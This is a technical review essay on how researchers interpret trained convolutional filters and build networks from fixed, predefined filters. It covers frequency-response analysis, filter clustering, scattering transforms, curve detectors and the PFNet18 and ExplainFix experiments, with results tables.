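Researchers read trained filters in roughly four ways, though few studies use all four. They compute the filters' frequency responses, group the filters by shape, fit a known formula to them, or replace them with the fitted versions and measure the change in the network's accuracy.

Pedram Hassanzadeh's group used frequency responses to study networks that help simulate turbulent flow. A simulation on a coarse grid misses eddies smaller than a grid cell, which affect the larger flow, so the group trained a convolutional network to estimate their effect from the coarse flow. The network in *Explaining the physics of transfer learning a data-driven subgrid-scale closure* (Subel, Guan and colleagues, 2022) has 11 layers, with 64 channels in each hidden layer. Each pair of input and output channels has its own 5×5 slice, so a hidden layer has 64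 × 64 = 4,096 slices.

The researchers could not interpret the raw weights, so they padded each 5×5 slice with zeros to 128×128, computed its Fourier transform, and grouped the slices with similar spectra. The groups were combinations of low-pass, band-pass and high-pass filters.

This alone isn't surprising, because any filter's response must be largest at low, middle or high frequencies. The padding adds no information, since the 128×128 spectrum still comes from only 25 weights. The researchers' ability to make predictions from the spectra is better evidence.

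For three pairs of flows, researchers took networks trained on the first flow and retrained a single layer on the second, using a tenth as much data. In one pair, the second flow's Reynolds number, a measure of how turbulent a flow tends to be, was 100 times the first's. Retraining layer 2 worked best in all three cases, although the conventional advice is to retrain the layers nearest the output. In the pair that went from decaying to continuously driven turbulence, retraining layer 10 barely helped.

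The filters' spectra suggest why. Some of the differences between the old and new flows were at large scales, and a network needs low-pass filters to adjust what it does at those scales. Retraining layer 2 turned several almost inactive filters into clear low-pass filters, whereas retraining layer 10 mostly produced filters with complicated spectra, some of them recognisably band-pass or high-pass. Subel and colleagues followed one of the new low-pass filters through the network and found that it had changed the activity at large scales but not the fine detail, as an engineer would expect from its frequency response.

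This nearly passes the prediction test, but only for the few filters that changed most. Subel and colleagues think explaining what the whole network has learned is currently too difficult because of the number of weights and the nonlinearities.

Darman, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Fourier analysis of the physics of transfer learning for data-driven subgrid-scale models*, repeated the analysis for ocean currents, with a nine-layer network and four kinds of flow. Two consisted of eddies that look much the same in every direction, and two formed jets that ran mainly east to west. The second layer learned the same mixture of filters for all four flows, although an engineer might expect the jets to produce filters with a preferred direction. Most of the learned filters were low-pass or high-pass, and the less common Gabor filters had no dominant orientation.

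The names of the filters are therefore little guide to which flow the network has learned, and changes in the filters' strength were more informative. On an unfamiliar flow, the network underestimated the activity at every layer. After Darman and colleagues retrained layer 2, filters that kept the same peak frequency responded more strongly at that frequency, and many others had shifted towards larger scales. The method records only one peak per filter, although some filters have several.

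### Clusters of depthwise filters

The strength of a filter's response at each frequency leaves out phase, so it can't distinguish a filter for lines from one for edges. In *Unveiling the Unseen*, Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024) sorted filters by shape instead. They studied depthwise filters in published networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

They collected more than a million 5×5 filters and more than a million 7×7 filters. They subtracted the mean from each filter and scaled the result to a standard length, so that only its shape remained. Then they trained a network called an autoencoder to compress each filter into one number between 0 and 1 and reconstruct the filter from that number. Decoding the numbers from 0 to 1 in order produced a continuous series of shapes, which they divided by eye into about ten types.

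Most of the types resemble a *difference of Gaussians* or its derivatives. A difference of Gaussians is a narrow blur minus a wider one. In one dimension, for example,

(0, 4, 8, 4, 0)/16 − (1, 4, 6, 4, 1)/16 = (−1, 0, 2, 0, −1)/16

An on-centre filter responds to a bright spot with darker surroundings and ignores uniform brightness. Engineers use such filters to find spots and edges, and neuroscientists use them to model cells in the retina. Babaiee and colleagues found on-centre filters, their negatives (off-centre filters), and derivatives of both, which respond to edges. They also found cross-shaped filters.

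A filter counted as clustered if it was similar enough to at least one shape on the strip. The table gives the percentage of 7×7 filters that met this criterion in four families of networks, all trained on the standard version of ImageNet.

| Family | Tiny | Small | Base | Large | Larger still |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 | 97.3 | – | 93.4 | 90.8 | 82.1 |
| ConvNeXt | 95.2 | 94.7 | 93.6 | 91.3 | – |
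| HorNet | 80.7 | 79.1 | 72.9 | 68.6 | – |
| MogaNet | 80.8 | 78.9 | 70.2 | 58.5 | 55.3 |

Babaiee and colleagues write that more accurate networks generally had a larger share of filters that clustered. This is true of some comparisons between families, but within each family in the table the share falls as the networks grow. The largest ConvNeXt V2 network is more accurate than the tiny one (86.3% against 83.0%), but a smaller share of its filters cluster. Pretraining it on a larger version of ImageNet brought that share back up to 92.4%.

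The matches can be loose. For 7×7 filters, the threshold corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match. Since 0.7² is 0.49, a filter could pass when the matching shape accounted for only about half of the sum of its squared weights. But random 7×7 filters would almost never pass, so the loose threshold doesn't explain the clusters.

A bigger problem for an engineer is the subtracted mean, which determines how a filter treats uniform brightness. Subtracting the mean gives a low-pass blur a positive centre and negative surroundings, so it looks like a difference of Gaussians, which is band-pass. The sum of the original weights distinguishes the two, but Babaiee and colleagues report it only as a distribution for each cluster.

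The clusters also depend on the training data. ConvMixer, another network with depthwise filters, learned filters with no clear patterns when trained on only ten ImageNet classes or on the small CIFAR-10 dataset. This is further evidence against Hadji and Wildes's claim that the architecture alone determines the filters.

Even on the full ImageNet, only 57% of ConvMixer's filters clustered, and many looked like noisy versions of the standard shapes. Babaiee and colleagues therefore initialized another copy with differences of Gaussians and related filters instead of random weights. After 50 passes through the data, 96% of its filters clustered, and it was 69.0% accurate, compared with 66.4% for a copy initialized with random weights. They ran this experiment only once, but it suggests that the noise in the original filters wasn't useful.

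Filters in deeper layers are harder to describe. In ConvNeXt V2, the share of cross-shaped filters grows with depth, and nearly all the common types in the last layer are cross-shaped. Babaiee and colleagues don't know the right formula for these filters. The sum of a horizontal and a vertical bell curve comes close, but its centre is too weak. They also couldn't explain why one late layer in the tiny HorNet has almost no recognisable filters when the layers on either side are normal.

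The tiny ConvNeXt V2 has 6,624 depthwise filters with 49 weights each, or about 325,000 of the network's 28 million weights. Reading every depthwise filter would cover about 1% of the weights. Most of the rest are in the pointwise mixing.

### From clusters to formulas

The same group then tested whether different networks share their filters. In *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis* (2024), Babaiee and colleagues copied depthwise filters from networks trained on one dataset, froze them, and trained the remaining weights on another. The frozen filters worked well even in deep layers, which researchers had expected to be specialised for the original classes. Filters from larger datasets worked better.

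The specialisation presumably lies in the pointwise mixing, which determines what each channel carries. This makes the filters easier to name, but the names are less informative about what the network detects.

In *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs* (2025), the group reduced the set to eight. According to this paper, most trained depthwise filters are approximately a·F + b, where F is one of the eight filters, a is a scale and b is a constant added to every weight. Networks that used only these eight filters, without adjusting them, classified ImageNet with more than 80% accuracy. The constant again matters to an engineer because in a 7×7 filter it changes the response to uniform brightness by 49b, which can turn an edge filter into one that also measures brightness.

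Tony Lindeberg works on scale-space theory, which describes images mathematically at different levels of blur. In *Modelling and Analysis of the 8 Filters from the "Master Key Filters Hypothesis"* (2025), Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari model the eight filters with formulas. Each filter is modelled as a blur followed by subtractions of neighbouring values, which is also how Sobel is built. The blur is a version of the bell curve designed for pixel grids, and a single number, the scale, sets its width.

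They found the scale by measuring how widely each learned filter's weights spread around the centre and choosing the blur with the same spread. They also tried the scale that minimised the differences between the weights. The measurements suggested that each filter is nearly separable, meaning it is close to the product of a column and a row, and that the off-centre filters are shifted by about half a pixel.

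Lindeberg and colleagues then replaced the learned filters in networks with the idealised ones, and the networks still performed well. This is a much stronger test than visual resemblance, because a small difference that the network relied on would reduce its accuracy. It also makes recalculation partly possible, since an engineer with the formula can double the scale and write down the new weights, but can't tell from the formula which scale would suit a new task.

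### A network rebuilt from standard filters

Ilya Kuprov's group at the University of Southampton replaced a whole network, DEERNet, with standard components, although it wasn't a convolutional network. DEERNet helps chemists measure distances in proteins. The chemists attach two magnetic labels to a protein and record a signal that oscillates at a frequency proportional to 1/r³, where r is the distance between the labels. A real sample contains a range of distances, and the signal includes noise and a slowly changing background. DEERNet takes 256 points from the signal and estimates how common each distance is.

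The simplest version has two fully connected layers, in which every unit has a separate weight for every input. The hidden units are in no particular order, so the weights look like noise. Amey, Keeley and colleagues (2019), in *Neural network interpretation using descrambler groups*, looked for a way to recombine the hidden units so that, read in order, their values would form smooth curves. They chose a matrix P to minimise

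‖D·P·W·X‖²

where X contains the training signals, W the first layer's weights, and D calculates second derivatives, which are large where a curve bends sharply. P has to be a rotation. Otherwise the easiest way to make everything smooth would be to set P to zero.

The recombined weights formed a regular pattern of waves. Their Fourier transform showed that the layer removes high-frequency noise with a low-pass filter, removes the background with a notch filter at zero frequency, and stretches the frequency axis to compensate for the cube in 1/r³. The second layer turns fast oscillations into short distances and slow ones into long distances.

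Amey and colleagues checked this by building a replacement without a neural network. They combined two off-the-shelf filters, a high-pass one for the notch and a low-pass one, with a matrix calculated from the known physics. In the example they show, the replacement's distances agree reasonably well with the correct ones. They report that it matches the network on a large set of signals if someone occasionally adjusts the filters' cutoffs, but they give no accuracy figure. An engineer can't easily make those adjustments to the original network, and each one had a physical explanation.

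A search for smooth patterns may find them whether or not the network uses them. *On the limits of neural network explainability via descrambling* (Sule, Spencer and Czaja, 2023) derives the exact solution to the minimisation, which assigns the strongest pattern in the hidden layer to the slowest wave, the next strongest to the next slowest, and so on. The method therefore produces slow waves on the output side of the layer even if the original units have nothing to do with waves.

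Sule and colleagues also found that the best rotation isn't unique. They computed it in four ways and got four different rotations, but the recombined weights looked nearly the same each time, and all had the notch. The physics equation the network learned to invert contains similar cubic curves, which supports the interpretation.

An engineer can check the notch more simply by using the layer's original weights. A rotation can't change the overall strength of a layer's response to an input, so if the layer really removes constant signals, its original weights must also give a response near zero to a constant. The same test works for every other input frequency, so the engineer needs the rotation only to see what the layer does with the frequencies it doesn't remove.

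### Filters as templates

Danilo Mandic and others interpret each filter as a picture of what it detects. Radar engineers use *matched filters*, which are copies of the expected pulse. They slide the copy along the received signal, multiply the two point by point, and add up the products. The sum is largest where the pulse is. If the noise is equally strong at all frequencies, no other linear filter makes the pulse stand out more. A convolutional layer computes the same sliding sum, so *Demystifying CNNs for Images by Matched Filters* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes each of its filters as a template. ReLU then discards negative matches, and max-pooling keeps the strongest one.

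They tested this on handwritten digits with a single layer of ten 20×20 filters. Each filter was the average of all the training images of one digit. The images were also 20×20, so each filter produced one number, and the predicted digit was the one whose filter produced the largest number. Without any training, these averages classified 57% of the digits correctly. Training the filters from that starting point raised accuracy to 90%, and training from random weights gave 89%.

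Most of the errors before training involved the digit 8, which shares strokes with many other digits. In a toy example with three pixels, let a 3 be (0, 1, 1) and an 8 be (1, 1, 1), and use the digits themselves as filters. A 3 then scores 2 on both filters, so the scores don't show which digit it is. If the filter for 8 becomes (2, 0.5, 0.5), a 3 scores 2 on its own filter and 1 on the other, while an 8 scores 2 on the filter for 3 and 3 on its own. The new filter gives most weight to the stroke that a 3 lacks, so it no longer looks like an 8.

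The matched-filter account therefore explains the first 57%, but the improvement to 90% came from filters that had come to differ from the average digit. A person may still be able to interpret those filters as pictures of what distinguishes one digit from the others.

The account is also too general to show that filters are readable. Every filter, even one with random weights, is a matched filter for the pattern its weights form. A filter is readable if a person can say what that pattern is. Li and colleagues could identify the patterns partly because their filters, unlike a 3×3 filter in the tenth layer, were as large as the image and acted directly on pixels.

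### Ordinary convolutions and the curve detectors

The evidence is thinnest for the deeper layers of networks with ordinary convolutions. Babaiee and colleagues looked at random samples of such filters from VGG, ResNet and DenseNet and saw no structure in them. Hadji and Wildes reported Gabor-like filters throughout two of these families, but their error measure can't establish whether the filters are Gabor-like.

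Ordinary filters may look like noise because their slices can compensate for one another. Suppose two channels carry the same signal. Adding a random pattern to one channel's slice and subtracting it from the other's wouldn't change the output. Both slices would look random, even if they summed to a Sobel filter. This can't happen in a depthwise filter, which has only one slice. To read an ordinary filter, a person therefore has to look at all its slices together.

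In *Curve Detectors* (*Distill*, 2020), Cammarata and colleagues studied a family of channels in InceptionV1 that respond to curves. They first checked this by looking at photographs that activated each channel and by testing the channels on artificial curves with different radii and orientations. As they rotated a curve, the channel that had responded to it gradually stopped, and the channel for the next orientation began to respond. A polysemantic channel would also have responded strongly to something other than curves.

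*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) explains how the weights produce this behaviour. The first layer has Gabor filters. Later layers combine their outputs into detectors for lines and short curves, and then for longer curves. At each position, a curve detector has positive weights for lines and short curves that align with its curve, and negative weights for those oriented against it.

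A simplified arch detector shows how a filter can be read from its weights. It gives a weight of +1 each to a rising line on the left, a flat line in the middle and a falling line on the right. A falling line on the left, a vertical line in the middle and a rising line on the right each get −1.

| Input | Left | Middle | Right | Sum | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arch | +1 | +1 | +1 | 3 | 3 |
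| Straight horizontal line | 0 | +1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Upside-down arch | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Without the negative weights, the upside-down arch would score 1, the same as a straight line. Rotating the whole arrangement gives the weights for other orientations, and the researchers found that the learned curve detectors are approximately rotated copies of one another.

They then used this understanding to write their own curve detectors. They started with an empty network and set the weights by hand, from the Gabor filters up to the curves, without copying the trained weights or using any training data. The resulting channels responded to curves much as the originals did, though not identically.

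This is the strongest evidence that people can read learned filters, because a failure would have been obvious. A mistaken account of five layers of weights would be unlikely to produce a working curve detector, whereas someone who mistakes a noisy 3×3 grid for an edge filter may never find out. The hand-written version passes the recalculation test for orientation, since rotating the design gives the weights for a new angle. The evidence also comes from ordinary convolutions several layers into a network, where inspecting single slices had been least successful.

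The work on curve detectors covers only one small family of channels in one network, and it took the researchers a great deal of effort. The detectors are also fairly early in InceptionV1, where the input channels still have simple names like "line at 45°". Curves are also unusually easy to specify. An engineer can write down where each piece of an arch should go, but nobody has a comparable specification for a dog's head.

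## The case for fixing filters before training

Babaiee and colleagues found that eight filter shapes could replace most of the depthwise filters in trained networks. If training keeps producing the same few shapes, an engineer could choose the shapes beforehand and train only the weights that combine their outputs. The filters would then be readable from the start, because the engineer picked them for a reason.

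Almost any choice of filters seems to work. *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing* (2025) describes ResNets that kept their random initial depthwise filters and learned only the pointwise mixing. They were nearly as accurate as fully trained ResNets on CIFAR and ImageNet. ResNets with learned depthwise filters and frozen random mixing did far worse, although comparing the two is uneven because the mixing has many more weights than the filters. Still, if random filters nearly suffice, an engineer probably loses little accuracy by choosing filters with a known purpose.

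### The scattering transform

Stéphane Mallat, a mathematician known for work on wavelets, wanted filters whose output hardly changes when an image shifts or bends a little. A handwritten 3 is still a 3 if it moves two pixels to the left or leans slightly. But the output should change when a deformation is large enough to turn a 1 into a 7.

In *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks*, Bruna and Mallat (2012) describe the *wavelet scattering transform*, a network of fixed filters with this property.

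1. Convolve the image with *wavelets*, which are short waves that fade at both ends. Bruna and Mallat use the Morlet wavelet, a Gabor filter with a small correction that makes its weights sum to zero, so it ignores uniform brightness. Stretching one wavelet by powers of two and rotating it produces the whole set. Each wavelet has a cosine version and a sine version.
2. Take the modulus. At each position, square the cosine and sine outputs, add them, and take the square root.
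3. Average the result over a bell-shaped window about 2^J pixels wide, where the engineer chooses J.
4. Go back to the moduli from step 2, before the averaging, and put them through steps 1 to 3 again.

A wave that repeats every four samples shows what the modulus does. Let the cosine filter be (−1, 0, 2, 0, −1)/4 and the sine filter (1, 0, −1)/2.

```
signal          1   0  -1   0
cosine output   1   0  -1   0
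sine output     0   1   0  -1
modulus         1   1   1   1
```

The cosine and sine outputs each average to 0, as they would for any long signal, because the weights of each filter sum to zero. The modulus averages to 1, the strength of the wave. Moving the wave one sample to the right changes both filter outputs, but the modulus is still 1 everywhere.

The averaging discards any variation in the modulus, which is why the transform needs a second round. Suppose another signal contains the same wave at twice the strength, but only half the time. Its average modulus is also about 1, so the first round gives nearly the same output for both signals. But the second signal's modulus alternates between stretches of 2 and 0, and a longer wavelet responds to that alternation. Bruna and Mallat give an example with two image textures that have the same power spectrum. The first round couldn't separate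 them, but in the second round, the squared distance from one texture to the other's average was five times that other texture's variance.

Two rounds of wavelet filtering and modulus are usually enough. On photographs from the Caltech-101 dataset, the blurred image and the first two rounds together held at least 95% of the signal's energy at every window size. The second round needs only wavelets coarser than the one used in the first, because the modulus varies more slowly than the wave it came from. With eight directions and three scales (J = 3), this gives 217 channels: 1 blurred copy of the image, 24 from the first round and 192 from the second.

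An engineer can describe each of these channels in words, for example "fine vertical stripes whose strength varies slowly from left to right". Rotating the image by one step moves the responses to the channels for the next direction, so the engineer can predict some changes in the output without running the network.

### What the transform guarantees

For a smooth deformation that turns an image x into x′, the scattering output S satisfies

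‖S(x′) − S(x)‖ ≤ C · m · ‖x‖ · (D/2^J + G)

where m is the number of rounds, D is the furthest that any point moves, in pixels, and G is the largest rate at which the movement changes from one place to the next. C is a constant that doesn't depend on the image.

A shift moves every point equally, so G is 0. If J is 5, shifting an image by two pixels makes the bracket 2/32, or about 0.06. Stretching a 200-pixel-wide image by 1% around its centre moves the edges by one pixel, and the bracket is 1/32 + 0.01, or about 0.04. A wider window makes the output less sensitive to shifts but also less informative about where things are.

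Shifting an image doesn't change the magnitudes of its Fourier transform, but a small deformation can change them a lot. Stretching an image by 1% lowers every frequency by about 1%, so a wave at Ω = 0.1 moves by 0.001 and one at Ω = 3 moves by 0.03. The higher-frequency wave can move entirely outside its old place in the spectrum, making the two spectra very different. A high-frequency wavelet covers a proportionally wider band, so the stretched wave usually still falls within it.

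Bruna and Mallat also show that the distance between two outputs never exceeds the distance between the two images, so the transform doesn't amplify noise. A learned network may be just as stable, but an engineer would have to test it to find out.

Without a value for C, the deformation bound describes how the change grows with the deformation but not how large it is. The bound also doesn't guarantee that images of different objects get different outputs, which a classifier needs.

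### Fixed wavelets with learned mixing

In 2012, Bruna and Mallat reported state-of-the-art results on handwritten digits and textures with scattering networks. Photographs were much harder. *Deep Network Classification by Scattering and Homotopy Dictionary Learning* (2019) reports that a linear classifier on the scattering output correctly classified only 26.1% of ImageNet photographs. Adding a learned dictionary, a set of patterns that can be combined a few at a time to describe each output, raised this to 51.6%.

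As a compromise, *Scaling the Scattering Transform* (2017) replaced a ResNet's early layers with the fixed transform and kept ten learned layers on top, including their 3×3 filters. It showed that fixed wavelets can replace the early layers of a standard network, where learned filters most resemble Gabor filters anyway.

Zarka, Guth and Mallat (2020), in *Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks*, fixed the spatial filters throughout. Their network repeats the same stage at several scales. Each stage filters every channel with a low-pass filter and with wavelets in eight directions, keeping every second position. Each wavelet comes in four phases: cosine, sine, and the negatives of both. ReLU then loses no information, because the values it removes from one filter's output remain in the output of that filter's negative. A learned pointwise layer mixes the results into fewer channels.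 A second learned pointwise step expands the channels, sets small values to zero, and mixes the rest into fewer channels.

The wavelets and ReLU are meant to move the averages of different classes apart, and the thresholding is meant to reduce the variation within each class. Zarka and colleagues track both with the Fisher ratio, which compares the distance between class averages with the spread around them. On CIFAR-10, the ratio rose from 1.8 for the raw images to 40 after eight layers, although it fell at one layer.

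The table gives the percentage of images that each version classified correctly.

| Version | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Plain scattering | 72.3 | 27.0 |
| With learned mixing at every scale | 87.2 | 57.7 |
| With learned mixing and soft thresholding | 92.0 | 68.6 |
| With learned mixing and a thresholded ReLU | 92.4 | 70.3 |
| Standard ResNet | 91.2 | 69.8 |

Learning the mixing more than doubled accuracy on ImageNet, where the full network slightly outperformed ResNet-18. All the scattering versions kept their spatial filters fixed during training.

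However, the network is larger than ResNet-18, with 31.2 million parameters on ImageNet compared with 11.7 million. Its fixed filters turn each channel into 33, one for each combination of eight directions and four phases, plus one for the low-pass filter. A mixing layer that takes 512 channels and produces 512 therefore needs 512 × 33 × 512 weights, or about 8.7 million. The design replaces learned spatial filters with a much larger number of learned mixing weights.

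The deformation bound above applies to the plain transform and does not automatically extend to the network with learned mixing. Zarka and colleagues describe the mathematical properties of the learned mixing as a major open problem. In slides on a later version that goes back to the modulus, Guth reports matching ResNet-18's accuracy with 11 layers. This version again learns only the channel mixing.

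### Sixteen edge and line filters

Linse, Barth and Martinetz (2024) of the University of Lübeck used much simpler filters in *Convolutional Neural Networks Do Work with Pre-defined Filters*. Their pool contains sixteen 3×3 filters, eight for edges and eight for lines, in different orientations. One of the edge filters is the Prewitt filter divided by six. Each filter's weights sum to zero, and half of the filters are the other half with the signs reversed.

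A toy problem in Christoph Linse's doctoral thesis, *Towards Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks Through Visualization and Systematic Simplification* (2025), shows how a network can work with fixed filters. The task is to decide whether an image contains more horizontal or vertical dashes, each five pixels long, and two fixed line filters are enough to solve it.

```
horizontal        vertical

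-1  -1  -1        -1   2  -1
 2   2   2        -1   2  -1
-1  -1  -1        -1   2  -1
```

The network applies ReLU to both outputs, sums each over the image, and subtracts the vertical total from the horizontal one. An isolated horizontal dash of brightness 1 on a black background adds 30 to the horizontal total and 6 to the vertical one, so it raises the result by 24, while a vertical dash lowers it by 24. The sign of the result gives the answer, which was right for all 1,024 images. Only two mixing weights, +1 and −1, have to be learned, whereas Linse calculates that a network with learned 3×3 filters would need 36 weights.

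PFNet18 uses the same idea in every layer of ResNet18. The first layer applies all sixteen filters to each of the three colour channels. In later layers, each channel gets one filter, assigned in order and starting again from the first filter at channel 17. ReLU follows, and then a learned pointwise layer mixes the results. Each of these later layers has a ninth as many weights to learn as an ordinary 3×3 layer. PFNet18 has 1.46 million trainable parameters, 13% of ResNet18's 11.23 million.

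The claim that the filters are fixed depends on the ReLU between the filters and the mixing. Without it, a weighted sum of several filters' outputs equals the output of one new filter, whose weights depend on the learned mixing. Nine linearly independent 3×3 filters could be combined into any 3×3 filter, so training would in effect learn spatial filters. Removing this ReLU from PFNet18 lowered its accuracy on a flower dataset from 80.7% to 75.2%.

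### Where PFNet18 wins and loses

Linse and colleagues trained both networks from random weights on six datasets, five times each. The table gives the average accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Training images | PFNet18 | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 (varied objects) | 2,020 | 65.6 | 57.2 |
| Flowers102 | 2,040 | 80.7 | 73.4 |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 6,667 | 75.5 | 73.3 |
| Stanford Cars | 8,144 | 77.1 | 77.9 |
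| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 92.2 | 94.3 |
| CUB-200-2011 (birds) | 5,994 | 53.0 | 58.5 |

PFNet18 gained most on the two smallest datasets, which have only about 20 training images per class. Fixed filters plausibly help there because a network with fewer adjustable weights is less able to memorise its examples. The bird dataset doesn't fit this explanation very well, since PFNet18 did worst on it with only 30 images per class. People with so few images usually start from a network already trained on ImageNet, and these experiments don't show whether fixed filters would still help then.

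ResNet-18's 94.3% on CIFAR-10 is also higher than the 92.4% that Zarka and colleagues reported for their wavelet network. They claim in their abstract that the network matches ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10, but in their table they compare it with ResNet-20, which is much smaller than ResNet-18 despite the higher number in its name.

To find out whether the choice of filters mattered, Linse and colleagues varied it on the flowers.

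| Filters in PFNet18 | Accuracy on Flowers102 |
|---|---|
| Edge and line filters, fixed | 80.7 |
| Edge and line filters, then trained | 80.1 |
| Random filters, fixed | 74.0 |
| Random filters, then trained | 74.5 |

Training the filters made almost no difference, whether they started as edge and line filters or as random ones. The edge and line filters beat the random ones by nearly 7 points, and the random ones did about as well as ResNet18. Part of that gain may not come from the filters' shapes. The edge and line filters also sum to zero, so they don't respond to uniform brightness, while random filters generally do. Testing random filters adjusted to sum to zero would show how much of the gain comes from this difference.

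The result on the flowers also depends on another fixed filter. Three of ResNet18's *skip connections*, which carry channels past a pair of layers, keep only every second pixel in each direction. This can cause *aliasing*, which for example turns stripes one pixel wide into solid black or solid white, depending on which pixels remain. Signal-processing engineers normally prevent it by blurring first. Without a blur, PFNet18 scored 72.4% on the flowers, below ResNet18's 73.4%. Linse and colleagues added a small Gaussian blur at these three places, which raised PFNet18's accuracy to 80.7% but ResNet18's only to 74.4%.

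A textbook remedy improved the result by 8 points, which is a good argument for involving an engineer. The improvement also suggests that learned filters had been compensating for a flaw in the architecture that fixed filters can't compensate for.

PFNet18 needs about a seventh as many multiplications and additions as ResNet18, but it ran more slowly on the researchers' graphics card, taking 37 milliseconds per forward pass compared with 27. Graphics cards handle a few large operations better than many small ones.

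### Larger versions

In the thesis, Linse gave every channel all the filters in the pool rather than one. With nine filters, the network has as many trainable parameters as ResNet18, and with eighteen it has about twice as many.

| Network | Flowers102 | Birds | Aircraft | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 edge and line filters | 84.3 | 61.3 | 79.7 | 82.6 | 67.6 |
| 18 edge and line filters | 85.2 | 63.0 | 81.7 | 83.7 | 70.2 |
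| 9 random filters | 78.8 | 60.3 | 74.6 | 79.8 | – |
| 18 random filters | 81.2 | 62.7 | 77.6 | 82.0 | – |
| ResNet18 | 73.4 | 58.5 | 73.3 | 77.9 | 69.6 |

The loss on birds became a gain, so PFNet18's poor result there probably came from its small size or its single filter per channel rather than from the use of fixed filters. The thesis abstract reports gains over ResNet18 of 5 to 11 percentage points with the same number of parameters, but the table shows gains of 2.8 to 10.9 points for the nine-filter network, which is the one of equal size.

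On ImageNet, the nine-filter network was 2 points behind, and the larger one was slightly ahead with twice the parameters. Linse suggests that the restriction mainly prevents overfitting, which is less of a problem with more than a million training images.

The random filters did surprisingly well, and with eighteen filters they were almost as accurate on birds as the engineer-chosen edge and line filters. But they were much less reliable. On aircraft, the nine-filter network's accuracy had a standard deviation between runs of 3.7 points with random filters and 0.2 points with edge and line filters.

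### Freezing the filters of a standard network

In *ExplainFix*, Gaudio, Faloutsos and colleagues (2023) kept the standard architectures but froze every filter larger than 1×1 at its starting value. They trained everything else, including the pointwise mixing, and compared several ways to set the starting values.

- Ones: every weight is 1, which makes a box blur.
- DCT2: each filter is a cosine pattern picked at random from a standard set, the same kind that JPEG compression uses. There are nine such patterns for a 3×3 filter.
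- GHaar: each filter is a random mixture of three patterns, which are products of one cosine running down the filter and another running across it. The basic patterns include the Prewitt filter.
- Psine: each filter is a random weighted sum of products of waves, with each product raised to a whole-number power.
- GuidedSteer: a program finds the main patterns in the filters of a network trained on ImageNet and measures how strongly each layer uses them. It then draws new random filters with similar statistics.

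They also tried freezing the filters of random and ImageNet-trained networks without changing them at all.

Gaudio and colleagues call a filter *steered* if it is a weighted combination of several basic patterns. The name comes from filters that an engineer can rotate by changing the weights. For example, adding the Prewitt filters for vertical and horizontal edges gives a filter for diagonal edges.

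```
1  0 -1        1  1  1        2  1  0
1  0 -1   +    0  0  0   =    1  0 -1
1  0 -1       -1 -1 -1        0 -1 -2
```

GHaar, Psine and GuidedSteer produce steered filters, while Ones and DCT2 don't.

They tested these networks on two medical datasets. CheXpert has about 223,000 chest X-rays for training, and the task was to detect five conditions. BBBC038v1 has 670 microscope images for training, and the task was to mark particular regions in them. On the X-rays, networks with steered fixed filters were about as accurate as fully trained ones. On the microscope images they were as good or better, and GHaar was clearly ahead. Networks with unsteered filters did worse.

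The evidence for GHaar's lead is weaker than it looks. For each method, Gaudio and colleagues trained six networks, chose the best, and averaged its test score over the second half of training. The resulting confidence interval measures how much that one network's score fluctuated, so it leaves out the variation between separately trained networks. However, they report broadly similar results from averaging over all the networks and from a second set of 36 networks.

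The results are also discouraging for anyone who wants readable filters. Each DCT2 filter is a single, standard pattern with a known frequency in each direction, but these filters performed worse than the random mixtures. With Psine, an engineer chooses the family of filters but has no reason for choosing any particular one. GuidedSteer still needs learned filters because it takes its statistics from them.

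### The one filter in a hundred

Gaudio and colleagues then asked how many of the fixed filters a network needs. To estimate how much the output depends on each filter, they scored it by multiplying its weights by their gradients, and they set the lowest-scoring filters to zero. They trained the remaining weights on the X-rays and compared the result with a fully trained network.

When the researchers started from filters trained on ImageNet, they could keep as few as 1% in ResNet50, 5% in DenseNet121 and 15% in EfficientNet-b0, so "1 in 100" is the most favourable of the three results. When they started from random filters, they had to keep 5%, 10% and 15%, respectively.

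A filter here means a single slice of nine weights. ResNet50 has 11.3 million spatial weights, or roughly 1.26 million slices, so keeping 1% still leaves a person about 12,600 to read. The remaining slices are also important, since removing less than 3% of the highest-scoring slices reduced a network's accuracy to chance level.

Removing whole channels along with the unnecessary filters cut ResNet50 to 21% of its original size, and it trained 17% faster. EfficientNet-b0, where spatial filters make up only 5% of the weights, trained just 3% faster with its filters fixed.

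Chest X-rays may be an unusually easy case because they all show the same body parts in roughly the same position. Gaudio and colleagues also point out that the outlines of the heart, ribs and diaphragm are large, low-frequency structures. A network for classifying everyday photographs might need many more of its filters, and experiments on two medical datasets can't rule that out.

### What the authors mean by explainable

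For Mallat's group, a network is understandable if mathematicians can prove what its parts do. Zarka and colleagues prove, for example, that thresholding reduces the variation within classes if the data consist of many bell-shaped clusters with suitably sparse centres. They acknowledge that their bounds explain the rise in the Fisher ratio only qualitatively. This kind of explanation is about classification in general, so it wouldn't help someone who wants to know why the network mistook a particular wolf for a husky.

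Linse calls the pre-defined filter networks more transparent because their filters are familiar and each rectified output records only one kind of edge or line. That is true of each filter on its own, but filters in a deep layer detect edges and lines in channels produced by learned mixing, rather than in the original image.

As further evidence, Linse and colleagues generated images that strongly activate particular outputs by starting from noise and repeatedly changing the pixels. PFNet18's image for "cougar face" shows one head with two eyes and ears, while ResNet18's images look more like textures. The researchers picked the images by hand. In his thesis, Linse warns that this method can stop at an image very different from the one that would activate the output most, and that the steps that make the images look natural can add patterns of their own. He also suggests that even a network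 for recognising simple shapes may be too complex for people to understand from its weights.

Gaudio and colleagues say they explain the model rather than its outputs. Their tool breaks each layer's filters into cosine patterns and shows the strength of each pattern in a heat map, with one column per layer. The maps suggested that high-frequency filters and many late layers contributed little, so the researchers removed most of the filters. They argue that an explanation should lead to decisions like this one, whereas highlighting the important parts of an X-ray may help a physician trust a diagnosis but doesn't show how to improve the network.

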